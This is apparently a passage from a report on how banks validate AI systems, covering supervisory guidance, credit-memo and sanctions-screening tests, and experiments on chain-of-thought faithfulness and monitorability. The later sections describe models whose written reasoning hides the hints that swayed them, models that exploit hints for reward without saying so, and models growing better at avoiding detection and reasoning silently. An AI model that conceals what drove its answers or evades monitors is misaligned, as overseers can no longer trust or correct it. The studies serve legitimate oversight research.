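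Examiners should give more weight to the consequences of failure, the freedom to act that the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may need more direct human oversight and "more independent validation".

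This framework includes challenge again, but its independence is less certain. One of the sixteen components is "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", and another concerns model risk management. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some of the existing principles may be instructive for AI, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. Reasons for adapting it include how fast a model changes, how much its outputs vary and how much the bank depends on an outside supplier. A slow, separate validation is impractical when a supplier updates its model every few weeks, but frequent changes and variable outputs also increase a bank's need for independent review.

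Besides a human in the loop, the OCC describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. This is close to the old idea of influence, because someone with formal authority who could not stop the system in time would not qualify.

It is uncertain how much weight banks will give all this. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and does not require them to assess themselves with it. Schroeder observes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it is not binding. A bank that knows which framework its examiners use has an obvious reason to prepare for it.

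The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Many banks use this kind of output-level challenge. The OCC does not say how many errors the reviewer found, so readers cannot tell how good the check was.

### Other countries and the Financial Stability Board

British supervisors define a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its statement SS1/23 in 2023, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's definition includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes credit memos can fall within it. The authority expects validation to provide independent and effective challenge to a model's development and use.

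Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expressly includes AI and machine learning in its guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027 and also covers insurers. Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that include generative AI and agents. Its 2024 paper described banks that sent their higher-risk AI to independent validators and used peer review for the rest. Supervisors in all three countries either fit AI into their approach to model risk or wrote something specific for it, while the US agencies excluded generative AI and left guidance on it for later.

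The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, may bring these approaches closer together. Bowman chairs its committee on supervision and regulation and announced a report on sound practices for adopting AI, with a draft for comment due in the third quarter of 2026. Meghji, who once worked at a federal banking agency, wrote in an August newsletter that the draft offers banks lighter governance for low-risk uses, and predicted that US examiners would be using the final version in 2027. This is one person's forecast, but the emphasis on materiality matches the April guidance.

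## Validating a language model application inside a bank

The April 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI, but US banks can still choose to validate a language model. Suppose a bank that lends to mid-sized companies uses an assistant to draft its credit memos. This use goes only a step further than the research digests that Bhattacharyya and colleagues list.

For each loan application, software fetches the borrower's accounts, repayment history and industry research. It sends them, with fixed instructions, to a language model the bank rents from an outside company. The model returns a four-page memo that ends with a recommendation (approve, approve with conditions or decline) and the reasons for it. A loan officer edits the memo and signs it.

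If the bank's validators are independent and have the authority to stop the assistant's use, the example mainly tests competence, meaning whether capable people have methods that would find the faults. It also shows a limit on influence, since the validators can get the instructions changed but can't make the vendor retrain the model.

### Judging the design without seeing the training

Nobody at the bank knows what data the vendor used to train the rented model. Even if the vendor disclosed all of it, that might not help much. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of training data at this scale.

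The validators can still examine what the bank built around the model. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) advises banks to document their own instructions and adjustments rather than try to audit a vendor's model. Breeden runs an analytics firm and is president of an international association of model risk managers.

Every language model has a limit on how much text it can process at once, so a validator should check what happens when a loan file exceeds it. If the software drops the last 40 pages, and the note about a pending lawsuit is on one of them, the memo will omit the lawsuit however good the model is.

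Validators can also ask whether each task needs a language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a simpler method, such as copying key sentences from the source, to see whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. In the credit memo, ordinary software can calculate the ratio of debt to earnings, and the language model can write the text around it.

The reasons given in the memo may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. A safer use of the memo is to trace each of its factual statements to a source, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest as a way to explain a single output. They consider a model's general behaviour much harder to explain and think the problem needs more research.

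### Rewording the request and repeating the run

Sensitivity analysis is harder with text than with numbers, because there is no obvious way to change a paragraph by 1 percent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose replacing words with synonyms, adding misspellings or changing the order of the retrieved documents, none of which should affect the substance of the answer. A validator of the credit memos can also make a change that should matter, such as doubling the company's debt, and check that the recommendation becomes less favorable.

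One run of each version is not enough, because the model's output is partly random. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), of the bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, therefore repeat the same request many times, each in a fresh session, and count the answers.

In one test, the prompt described a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments. It also included rules that classed anyone with a debt-to-income ratio between 30 and 50 percent as medium risk. The borrower's ratio is 40 percent, so the right answer is medium. The test ran a small Google model 100 times on each combination of five wordings and three randomness settings.

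The answers depended strongly on the wording, and the model sometimes called the borrower high risk. Telling it to review the ratio before answering did not fix this, and some alternative wordings made the results worse.

Under one wording, the model had to give the classification first and an explanation on the next line. In some responses it began with "High risk", worked out the 40 percent and then corrected the classification to medium. If Garcia-Lorite and Merino had counted the final classification instead of the first, every response to this wording would have been right. A bank would also have to choose which classification to count, because a loan officer who finishes the memo sees the correction, but software that copies the recommendation from the first line into a database records the error.

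To measure how far a rewording shifts the answers, they use the total variation distance. For two sets of answer shares p and q, it is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Suppose the credit assistant recommends approval in 90 of 100 runs and approval with conditions in the other 10. After a rewording, the counts are 70 for approval, 20 for conditions and 10 for decline. The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.20. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if the two sets had no answer in common.

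The same measure can show when a detail that should be irrelevant affects a model's answers. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best music album ever, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 percent of runs at the lowest randomness setting. After they added that the user was American, *Abbey Road* became the most common answer, and the distance from the original answers was 0.54. Such a shift is harmless in a question about music, but it would be a serious problem for a bank if it appeared when a validator added the owner's nationality to a loan file.

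Repetition takes a lot of work, however. If validators ran each of 50 loan files 100 times with each of 10 wordings, the assistant would write 50,000 memos, and someone would have to sort them by recommendation. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. And validators can't anticipate every wording, although that matters less for the credit assistant, whose instructions are fixed, than for a chatbot.

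### Grading memos without an answer key

Outcomes analysis would ideally compare the recommendations with what happened to the loans. But a default may take years, and the bank will never learn whether a company it turned down would have repaid. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks in 2011 to supplement back-testing of long-range models with early-warning measures and evaluation over shorter periods.

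The validators could avoid the wait by testing the assistant on old loans, but a good result might be misleading. They could give it files from 2019 and see whether it recommends declining the companies that later failed. The vendor's training text may include news reports about those failures, so the assistant could do well because the model had learned what happened. The bank has no reliable way to rule this out.

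The bank therefore has to create its own reference answers, usually by having experienced credit officers grade a sample of memos. Bhattacharyya and colleagues split this grading into separate questions, such as whether the text covers the key points and whether the retrieved documents support each statement. Graders can check a figure by looking it up, but they may disagree about the recommendation on a borderline loan, so it helps to define a serious error in advance, such as a wrong figure or an omission that would have changed the decision.

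Hand grading is slow, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe automated methods. One program checks whether the source contradicts a statement. Another generates the text several times and flags inconsistencies as possible errors, but it misses any mistake the model makes every time. A third turns the text's main facts into questions, has a language model answer them separately, and compares the answers with the text. All three make mistakes, so people still have to grade a sample to find out how far the automated scores can be trusted.

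How much a clean sample proves is a matter of arithmetic. If a share p of all memos contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen memos is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean memos, the bound is 3/300, so the validators can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1 percent. A bank that writes 20,000 memos a year could still send out almost 200 seriously flawed ones annually. To support a rate below 0.1 percent, the officers would need to review 3,000 memos and find no serious errors, which at an hour each would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. One serious error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

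The bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose 5 percent of applicants have recently restated their accounts, which makes their files harder to interpret. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. If all 15 memos contain no errors, the error rate for these applicants could still be as high as 18 percent. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software to group texts by meaning and then sampling from each group, which would let the bank examine more of the unusual files. Running one ordinary file 300 times would not help, because it would measure the error rate only for that file.

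The calculation also assumes that graders notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 memos supports an error rate below 2 percent rather than below 1 percent. A bank can estimate the share of errors graders notice by planting some in memos and counting how many they find.

### Second models and silent updates

For a benchmark, the bank could give the same files to another vendor's model. If the two recommendations differ on 40 of 1,000 applications, the officers can examine those 40 closely. Agreement on the other 960 is less informative, because both models may make the same mistake. Nagaraj and Lee model an extreme case, in which AI agents share a foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath an application). In their model, adding more agents does not diversify away the risk from a fault in the foundation model. Different vendors' models share less,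 but their errors can still be correlated.

Comparison over time has a different problem. The vendor may change the model without telling the bank. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to validate material changes before using them, and a bank can't do that for a change it doesn't know about. Researchers avoid the problem by using a fixed version of the model. Sharma's *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* reports a pilot that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4 on 100 excerpts from public risk documents. Structured governance cut the rate of made-up content from 14.2 to 3.1 percent. A bank using a newer model would have to repeat the test to know its own rates.

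Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping the answer counts from validation and repeating the same requests later, which requires no access to the model's weights. Validators must allow for chance when they compare the counts. If approvals for one file fall from 90 in 100 runs to 80 in 100, the drop is only about two standard errors and may be noise. More runs would help show whether the change is real.

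Breeden argues that monitoring should take priority over validation before use, and that monitoring is useful only if managers are able and willing to switch the system off. To do so, they need a fallback that works at short notice, such as a second model already running alongside the first, or trained staff. In the imaginary bank, the loan officers would have to write the memos themselves, and after several years of editing drafts, some may never have written one.

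### What a low override rate can mean

The 2011 guidance treated frequent or successful overrides as a sign that a model needs revision. With a credit score, a bank can check whether overrides succeed by comparing borrowers who had passing scores with those whom officers approved despite failing scores. The 2026 text from the Federal Reserve and OCC does not mention overrides, but a bank can still keep records of them.

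An override is harder to define when the model's output is a memo, because the officer may reverse the recommendation, correct one figure or only improve the style. The bank can save both the draft and the signed version and have software list the differences, but someone has to decide which differences count as overrides. The bank should also record whether each reversal changed a rejection to an approval or an approval to a rejection, since loan officers have more reason to question rejections.

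Suppose that officers reverse 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and all 10 were wrong. The override record would be the same whether those were the only wrong recommendations or there were 90 others that the officers approved.

An independent grader can distinguish the two cases by examining 100 of the 990 memos that the officers left unchanged. The grader should find no wrong recommendations in the first case and about nine in the second. Without this check, a manager could present a low override rate as proof of quality. Breeden gives a reason to doubt that claim, citing psychological research that people who monitor for rare failures become desensitised, seldom spot unexpected ones and come to rely on the automated answer.

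### A sanctions-screening test with known answers

Credit memos are hard to validate partly because nobody knows the right recommendation. Sanctions screening has clearer answers. Banks compare customers' names with official lists of people they may not do business with, and most of the resulting alerts are false because many people have similar names. An analyst clears each alert or escalates it to an investigator.

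*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives on average than the best conventional method for matching names and addresses, and detected 11 percent more true matches. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* (Maheshwari, 2026) describes the validation of a real system that uses a language model to reduce alerts. It proposes measuring how much outputs vary with the prompt, how stable they are and how well they agree with human judgment, and concludes that generative AI improves precision and auditability under existing governance.

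Precision is the share of escalated alerts that should have been escalated. It can rise even as the system misses more listed people, so a validator also has to know how many it misses. Huyut (2026) measured both in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 were people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them. The rest included people whose names were the same as or similar to those of listed people.

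Conventional name matching raised the alerts. Three language models that a bank could run on its own computers then received each customer's record, the list entry and a 291-word policy. The policy allowed them to clear an alert only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was a different one. Small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. For comparison, Huyut applied a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

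For every 1,000 customers screened, the rule sent 24.4 innocent customers to investigators, while the three models sent 16.9, 7.0 and 0.6. Huyut had also set a safety test before the experiment, and all three models passed it. The share of listed people that a model missed could be at most 2 percentage points higher than the share the rule missed.

Then Huyut noticed that the rule had missed 1.8 percent of the listed people, which should have been impossible because none of them was supposed to have a conflicting date. A bug in the program that generated the customers had given 21 listed people conflicting dates. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent. The upper confidence bounds on the difference were between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so none of the models still met the safety standard.

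| Model | Innocent customers sent to investigators, per 1,000 screened | Listed people missed, without the 21 | Main cause of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.9 | 21 of 1,097 | Treated small date discrepancies as conflicts |
| Qwen | 7.0 | 24 of 1,097 | Cleared alerts against its own assessment |
| Gemma | 0.6 | 17 of 1,097 | Treated variants of a name as different names |

The three models would have passed because of a mistake in the test, and comparison with a simple rule exposed the mistake. JPMorgan's reviewers skipped that kind of comparison when they approved the new value-at-risk model in 2012.

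The Qwen model's errors are the most relevant to reviewing written reasoning. In 17 of its 24 misses, it correctly judged that the name was a variant and the date was compatible, but then cleared the alert, although the policy required escalation. An analyst who read only the reasons would have found nothing wrong. Software could easily catch this by comparing each decision with the stated assessments. Each model's decisions followed its assessments in at least 98.6 percent of alerts, so a small random sample could well contain no such contradictions.

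Huyut recommends that people review the alerts a model clears, because nobody else will look at them. That review may not be enough, because listed people are far rarer among a real bank's customers than they were in the test. They made up a tenth of all the test's customers, and about 1 in 100 of the alerted customers that the Gemma model cleared was a listed person. In a real bank, a few hundred cleared alerts would probably include none, so the bank would have to insert artificial customers whose status it knows.

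Validation should also test the whole process, because a validator who examined only the language model would overlook the largest source of misses. The conventional matching that came before the models found only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, so the other 31 percent never reached a model.

The exact miss rates may not carry over to other systems. The customers were artificial, and the models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so stronger models might do better. The models' 98 percent accuracy on dates is still worse than that of a simple program, which can compare two dates without error. Huyut therefore proposes leaving the dates to software and having the model judge only the names, though the study did not test that combination.

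### Whether to validate a general assistant

Validators of the credit memo assistant and the sanctions models know what those systems are for, but employees use a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot for anything from tidying an e-mail to analysing a contract. Of 13 banks that Risk.net canvassed for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026), only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate them according to the level of risk.

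Most banks avoided validating Copilot by classifying it as a productivity tool instead of a model, according to Risk.net's commentary *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. They feared falling behind competitors and saw validation as an obstacle. The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model."

Sharma, a senior vice-president at Citi, disagrees and wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before use. Sharma accepts that this validation cannot be as thorough as it is for a conventional model, so also recommends a library of approved prompts and calls human review the most important control against made-up content. Sharma thinks validation helps these controls by identifying where the system is weak.

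A bank can validate a particular use of a foundation model, as the credit memo example shows, and can keep employees from using the assistant for high-stakes work that nobody has tested. But the head of AI is right if validation means establishing that the model works for every possible request, since no sample could represent them all. Deciding by level of risk therefore seems reasonable, as long as someone independent checks the decision. Classifying Copilot as a productivity tool is less convincing, because an employee who asks it to assess a borrower faces much the same risks as one who uses a purpose-built assistant.

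Banks also disagree about who should be in charge of AI risk. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialist teams and another that wants senior leaders to oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise. Effective challenge requires both the knowledge to test a system, which specialists are more likely to have, and the power to stop its use, which senior leaders have more of.

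### AI systems as validators

Banks have so many new applications to examine that they have reason to automate the work. WatersTechnology's *Bot's job?* reported that some quantitative analysts doubted that AI could validate banks' models, while supervisors cautiously welcomed the idea. The consultancy Prometeia now sells a generative AI tool for this purpose, and its *Boosting regulatory assessment with GenAI* says the tool automates the validation of credit risk models, adapts to different countries' rules and reduces manual work. These are a seller's claims, and they are more about efficiency than about the share of flaws the tool finds.

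Breeden proposes a narrower role, in which a second language model checks the first one's messages. A language model may share the biases of the system it judges, but Breeden attributes this mostly to vague questions, such as whether a message is ethical. In Breeden's proposal, people write a list of statements that would be true of any acceptable message, the second model compares each sampled message with each statement, and doubtful messages go to a person.

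For the credit memos, one statement on the list could be that the memo's total debt matches the latest accounts. The second model could check this in all 20,000 memos, whereas officers might grade 300. The second model would probably be less useful for finding omissions that nobody thought to put on the list. The validators would also have to plant errors or grade some memos by hand to learn how many faults it misses.

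An AI validator has no bonus that depends on lending volume, which removes one bad incentive. It also has no standing in the bank, so somebody with authority has to act on what it finds. That person will soon start to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

Huyut's study includes a small example of an AI system helping with this sort of work. Huyut used Anthropic's Claude Code to write the experiment's code and later to trace the bug that had produced the false pass. Huyut reviewed all of the code, but the bug was found only after the main analysis. In the pilot, two faulty customers had raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8 percent, a clue that Huyut did not investigate at the time.

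## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A credit score's formula produces the score, so a validator who reads the formula is examining the model itself. Reading a language model's written reasoning tests conceptual soundness only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that its steps produced the answer. Whether it is faithful comes before how good the reviewers are, because even an excellent reviewer can't object to a factor that the text leaves out. Of the three conditions for effective challenge, faithfulness bears on competence, since a competent reviewer can do little with the wrong material.

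Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by changing something in the question and, if the answer changes, checking whether the reasoning mentions the cause. Nobody can judge faithfulness by reading alone, because an honest account and an invented justification can look the same.

### Anthropic's hint experiment

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons for them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts other early experiments, in which Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut the written steps short or inserted errors, and found that models could still get the right answer. In those cases the answer cannot have depended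 entirely on the steps.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the hint method to two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, say C.
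3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches on 50 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those 50, the rate is 15/50, or 30 percent. The other 150 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint had any effect.

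*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study that repeated the experiment, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Someone reading Claude's reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in three of four such cases. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so thoroughness did not indicate faithfulness. Anthropic also found that rewarding correct answers in further training raised the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

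### How much the rates vary

Both models from the Anthropic study are now old. Young tested 12 newer or comparable open-weight models on 498 questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and the other of graduate-level science. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Model size did not explain the differences, but newer models acknowledged hints more often than older ones in the two model families where Young could compare them.

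The rates also varied with the kind of hint and how the reasoning was judged. Young's main method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. The second method searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
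| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The 43-point gap for the professor is probably because the two methods count different things. Suppose the reasoning contains a statement that a professor favours C, a promise to work the problem out independently, and then an argument for C. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and might well decide that it did not. A human reviewer would at least see the professor's name and could ask the question again without it.

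Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost double Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A bank therefore can't treat a published faithfulness rate as a fixed property of a model. The comparisons between hints are more informative, and they are discouraging for lending, where a model is more likely to defer to a senior colleague or to last year's decision than to use a stolen answer key.

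### What the hint method can miss

The main objection to the hint method is that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be part of how the model reached the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write an argument for C, and that argument might then lead it to choose C. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by estimating how much of a hint's effect on the answer passes through the written text. A significant part did, even where the text never mentioned the hint. The study also found that the more times a model answers the same question, the more likely it is that at least one response mentions the hint.

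This is a good reason not to call all such reasoning fabricated. It is less reassuring for a reviewer, who usually sees one version and needs to know about the professor. If each version independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of five versions mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. It might therefore be worth generating several memos for each important loan, though someone would have to read them all.

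The counting is unreliable too. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, only 36 percent of the acknowledgements the automated judge reported were real, and the judge found only 31 percent of the real ones. Young compared automated judges with each other instead of having people label the cases. Young also counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, although a model nearly evenly split between two options may switch when almost any text is added.

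Other limits make the written reasoning look more accurate than it is. The method tests one planted influence at a time, so reasoning that mentions the professor may still misrepresent everything else that affected the answer. The questions were also all multiple-choice, whereas a credit memo leaves much more room to construct a justification.

Unfaithful reasoning also appears on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to such questions, such as giving the same answer to a question and its reverse. For instance, a model might say yes both when asked whether company A is a safer borrower than company B and when asked the reverse, and support each answer with different considerations that could look reasonable on their own. The study found that models trained to reason were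 generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

### The reasoning that reviewers actually see

Young searched the models' long working texts and their shorter answers for users for keywords related to the hints. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Keyword search is a crude method, but the difference is too large to dismiss. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

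A credit memo written by a language model is the model's answer, so a loan officer who reads only the memo may miss most of the available evidence. The bank may not be able to supply the rest. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let their customers inspect, in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the reasoning itself, while Anthropic offered different display settings, and some of its models omitted the reasoning by default.

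Even the summaries can be missing. The Stack reported in September that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up to 80 percent of the summaries were absent on long simulated cyber tasks. An ordinary bank can hardly expect to receive more complete summaries than the institute did.

### Less reliance on written steps in 2026

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes don't require proof of faithfulness. Its companion piece from December 2025, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, examined whether a second AI system could detect particular kinds of misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor this way, and longer reasoning was more revealing. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good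 cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

This lower standard suits a monitor that checks for known faults. It is less useful to a validator, who also looks for faults that nobody has described yet.

Later evidence suggests that even the lower standard is becoming harder to meet. GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI told Axios that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in September that the institute had found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", but that it was too early to call this a trend.

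By 2 December the institute was less tentative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models have also become better at avoiding detection in tests.

The most relevant result for anyone reviewing written reasoning is that Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and reached a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the tasks were almost too easy for Astra to give a precise estimate.

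A model that can't solve a problem without intermediate steps has to write them down, so the steps it writes are likely to be the ones it used. A model that could have reached the answer silently may write steps that played little part in reaching it. The figures don't show how often this happens, and they may not carry over from mathematics to lending. But a person may well need less than 40 minutes to decide whether to approve a simple loan once the borrower's financial information is assembled.

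OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change partly to ordinary progress. It measured how well models can solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the content of their reasoning when instructed to. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The first stage of training is mainly meant to lower this number. Some changes to models' architecture also improve their ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while later training and the use of AI-written training data can improve their control over what their reasoning contains.

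OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models improve. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

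Developers may be able to counteract the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. On other models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But reasoning can predict an answer very well without revealing where the answer came from. For example, a one-sided case for approving a loan strongly predicts a recommendation to approve it, even if the model reached that recommendation for other reasons.

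### Checking the argument instead of the process

A reviewer can also check the written reasoning as an argument, regardless of how the model reached its answer. If the facts are right and each step follows, the conclusion is correct. Mathematicians routinely judge proofs this way, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether its author first guessed the result.

Suppose a bank lends only to companies whose debt is at most four times their annual earnings. A memo written by a language model lists the applicant's total debt as $14 million and its annual earnings as $4 million, calculates a ratio of 3.5, and concludes that the company is within the limit. The loan officer can look up both figures in the accounts and repeat the division. This check works even if the model copied 3.5 from a broker's letter and added the calculation afterwards, because 14 divided by 4 is 3.5 whatever else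 is in the file. The officer also has to make sure that the $14 million includes all the debt.

Suppose the same memo recommends approval because sales have grown for five years, the managers are experienced and the company has never missed a payment. All three statements are true, and the officer finds a source for each. The memo omits that a customer responsible for 45 percent of sales is leaving in March. It also omits that the loan request included a note from the regional director supporting the deal, and that the model recommends declining when the note is removed. The recommendation is bad even though the officer found no errors in the memo.

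A further fact can overturn the second conclusion, but not the first, even if all the stated reasons are true. True reasons support a judgement only if they fairly represent the evidence, and the reviewer can't establish that from the reasons alone. The officer would have to read the loan file and form an independent view, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. An officer who knew about the director's note would know to look for what the memo left out. Faithfulness is therefore most valuable for judgements, where checking the argument is least sufficient.

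Sensitivity analysis can reveal such influences without relying on the written reasoning. Validators could run the assistant on 200 old loan files, with and without a note from the regional director. If the note raises the approval rate, the assistant has a fault, whatever reasons its memos give. The bank could then remove such notes before giving files to the assistant. Like the hint experiment, this test detects only the influences that someone thinks to look for.

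## Experiments on whether people notice flawed AI reasoning

Written reasoning helps reviewers only if they notice its flaws. Researchers usually test this by planting errors, so they know which texts are flawed. The detection rate is the share of flawed texts that reviewers flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound texts they flag. Researchers need both rates because a reviewer who flagged every text would have a perfect detection rate.

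These experiments mainly test competence, one of the three conditions for effective challenge, because participants were free to reject what they read and few had any stake in the AI system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Experiments with planted errors cover the first two of these factors.

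### Planted errors in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers in the United States one text each, along with a picture and a short description of a social situation. The text set out steps leading to a verdict on whether the behaviour in that situation was morally acceptable.

An AI model wrote the original texts, and two people checked that each was complete, consistent and true to the picture. Park and colleagues left some unchanged and put one error into each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest. For a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

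They also varied the verdict. The scenarios came from a test set whose annotators had agreed on a verdict for each one. Half of the texts ended with that verdict, and half ended with the opposite one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Text | Flagged as containing an error | When the verdict matched the test set | When the verdict was the opposite |
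|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers missed about six in ten omissions. Unlike a contradiction or a fabrication, a missing step leaves no sentence for a reader to point to. This is a concern for anyone reviewing credit memos, where the worst fault may be an omitted fact, such as the departure of a major customer. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

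The last two columns suggest that people judge reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the verdict looked wrong, readers flagged far more texts of every kind, including the sound ones, but they were not much better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. The gap in flagging rates between flawed and sound texts was 27 percentage points for omissions with the expected verdict and 21 with the opposite one. For contradictions it was 51 and 55. Some of the extra false alarms may have been reasonable, since an argument for a verdict that most people reject probably has a weak step somewhere.

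Unlike the users that supervisors worried about in 2011, these readers had nothing to gain from either verdict, but agreeing with a verdict still made them less critical. A loan officer who already likes the borrower would probably be less critical too, even without a bonus.

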